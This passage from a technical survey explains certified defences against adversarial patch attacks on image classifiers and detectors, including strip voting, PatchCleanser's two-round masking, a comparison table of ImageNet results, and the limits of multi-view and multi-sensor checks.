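In the stop-sign test, random noise lowered the undefended detector's score to 70.5%, while Auto-PGD left it at 95.1%. A strong iterative attack should do more damage than noise, so Auto-PGD may have been poorly tuned or more tightly limited. The attacks also appear to target the original models, not the defended ones. The comparison is therefore useful for judging side effects and running times, but gives little evidence of how well the defences would work against an attacker who knows about them.

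### Voting over image strips

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the system's output. Researchers measure it by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and for which the proof holds.

*(De)randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that classifies an image by combining votes from narrow vertical strips. The classifier receives one strip at a time, with the rest of the image blank, and its output counts as a vote for a class. A patch can influence only the votes from strips it touches.

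Take an image 32 pixels wide and strips 4 pixels wide. A strip can start at any of the 32 columns, and strips that run off the right edge continue on the left. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most:

5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips

In the worst case, the patch moves all eight votes it can affect from the leading class to its closest rival. Each moved vote reduces the lead by two, so a lead of more than 16 is safe. If the vote is 24 to 7, with one vote for another class, the attacker can narrow it to 16 to 15 at most, and the leading class still wins. This calculation doesn't depend on the patch's colours, so the proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

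The weakness of this method is that a narrow strip often contains too little of the object. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists its clean accuracy on ImageNet as only 44.4%.

### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), keeps most of the image visible. It covers a square area with a mask, classifies what remains, and repeats this with masks in other positions. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, set out the procedure:

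1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each masked image whose label differs from the majority and add every possible second mask to it in turn.
3. If its label never changes, return that label.
4. If no such label passes the test, return the majority label.

The masks must be large enough and close enough together for one of them to cover the patch completely, wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and the masks are placed s pixels apart, each mask must be p + s − 1 pixels wide. With p = 5 and s = 5, each mask is 9 pixels wide, and 36 masks cover an image 32 pixels wide.

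The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. When a patch is present, at least one mask covers it, and the label under that mask is correct whichever second mask the program adds. A mask that misses the patch may produce a wrong label, but one of the second masks then covers the patch and restores the correct label, so the wrong label cannot pass the second round.

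A set of 36 masks gives 36 · 37 / 2 = 666 combinations to check, including each mask on its own. In everyday use, 36 classifications are enough if all the labels agree.

Traffic signs are difficult for PatchCleanser because a mask over the centre can hide the digits that distinguish one speed limit from another. With a normally trained ResNet-50 and a patch covering 2.4% of the image, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8% of images. Training the classifier on images covered by pairs of masks raised this to 60.0%, but lowered clean accuracy with the defence from 96.1% to 93.7%. Without the defence, the normally trained network's clean accuracy was 99.2%. The 4.8% baseline probably understates PatchCleanser's performance, because its original version also trained on partly covered images.

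The next table compares certified defences on ImageNet against a patch covering about 2% of the image. The figures come from Lyu and colleagues and from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

| Defence | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | Strip votes | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| ViP | Votes from partial views, with a transformer | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| PatchCleanser | Two masks, with a transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |
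| PatchCURE | A more efficient successor to PatchCleanser | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | Up to four masks | 81.3% | 39.5% |

MRCert scores lower, but its certificate can also hold for an image that already contains a patch. PatchCleanser's cannot, because a patch that fools the classifier also breaks the agreement that the proof requires. When Zhou and colleagues attacked ImageNet images with a patch 16 pixels wide, MRCert returned a correct and certified label for 35.1% of the successful attacks, while PatchCURE did so for none. Certifying the full ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

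CertMask reports a higher certified accuracy of 75.5% with one round of masks, but its decision rule appears to have a gap. If the labels predicted under different masks disagree, the rule returns a class that appears exactly k times, where k is the number of masks that cover the patch. If there is no such class, it returns the majority class. Suppose 6 of 100 masks cover the patch, and under 93 of the other 94 the patch fools the classifier into predicting the same wrong label. The correct label then appears seven times, so no class appears exactly six times and the rule returns the wrong label. Until a proof rules out such cases, the 75.5% should not count as a guarantee.

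### What the certificates assume

These certificates usually cover one square or rectangular patch up to a fixed size in the image. On a 75-centimetre-wide traffic sign that fills the image, Saxena and colleagues' limit corresponds to a sticker about 12 centimetres across. Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers on one stop sign, an attack that a certificate for a single small patch does not cover.

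Protection against two patches is possible but much weaker. MRCert's strictest condition is equivalent to certifying a PatchCleanser-style defence against two patches. On ImageNet, 38.7% of images met this condition for patches 16 pixels wide and 15.6% for patches 32 pixels wide. With two patches of 48 pixels, neither PatchCURE nor a leading voting defence could certify any images.

A sticker also takes up more of the image as the car approaches, so it can exceed the patch size that the certificate covers. Cropping and resizing the sign avoids this, but the system has to find the sign first.

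Certificates also extend beyond single-label classifiers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers models that list several kinds of object in one image. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences for object detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. Against one patch, ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's average precision from 32.2% to 69.2%, while NutNet, which has no certificate, reached 87.4%. These scores come from one particular attack, so they do not measure how much either certified defence can guarantee. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also grows exponentially with the number of patches.

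Defences that mask one small patch of the image do not fit three-dimensional objects well. A small sticker on a car may appear as one such patch, but clothing or camouflage can cover almost the whole object. A mask large enough to hide the pattern would then also hide the person or the car.

### Checking another moment, viewpoint or sensor

A system can also compare several observations of the same object. Tracking does this over time, with mixed results in driving systems. A robot or drone can move its camera to view the object from another side. In Yuan and Zhang's tests, moving sideways would have exposed most of the printed patches that worked from less than a metre away. At one to three metres, however, the patches worked slightly better at steep angles, so a second view is not always enough.

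How the system combines the views also matters. Suppose an attack succeeds from each of three viewpoints independently with probability 60%. A majority vote makes the attack more successful:

3 · 0.6² · 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8%

If the system instead raises an alarm whenever the views disagree, the attack goes unnoticed only when it succeeds from all three, which happens 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time. An attacker can raise both figures by optimising the pattern over all three views.

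Disagreement is also common without an attack. In the stop-sign study by Wang, Luo and colleagues, YOLOv5 often missed even clean signs at long range. A car that treated every such miss as an attack would raise frequent false alarms.

Adding another type of sensor can expose attacks that look convincing from every camera angle. For example, a poster of a vehicle laid flat on the road has no height, so LiDAR should detect nothing standing there. However, Xie and colleagues showed in simulation that a second sensor stops helping once the attack targets it too.
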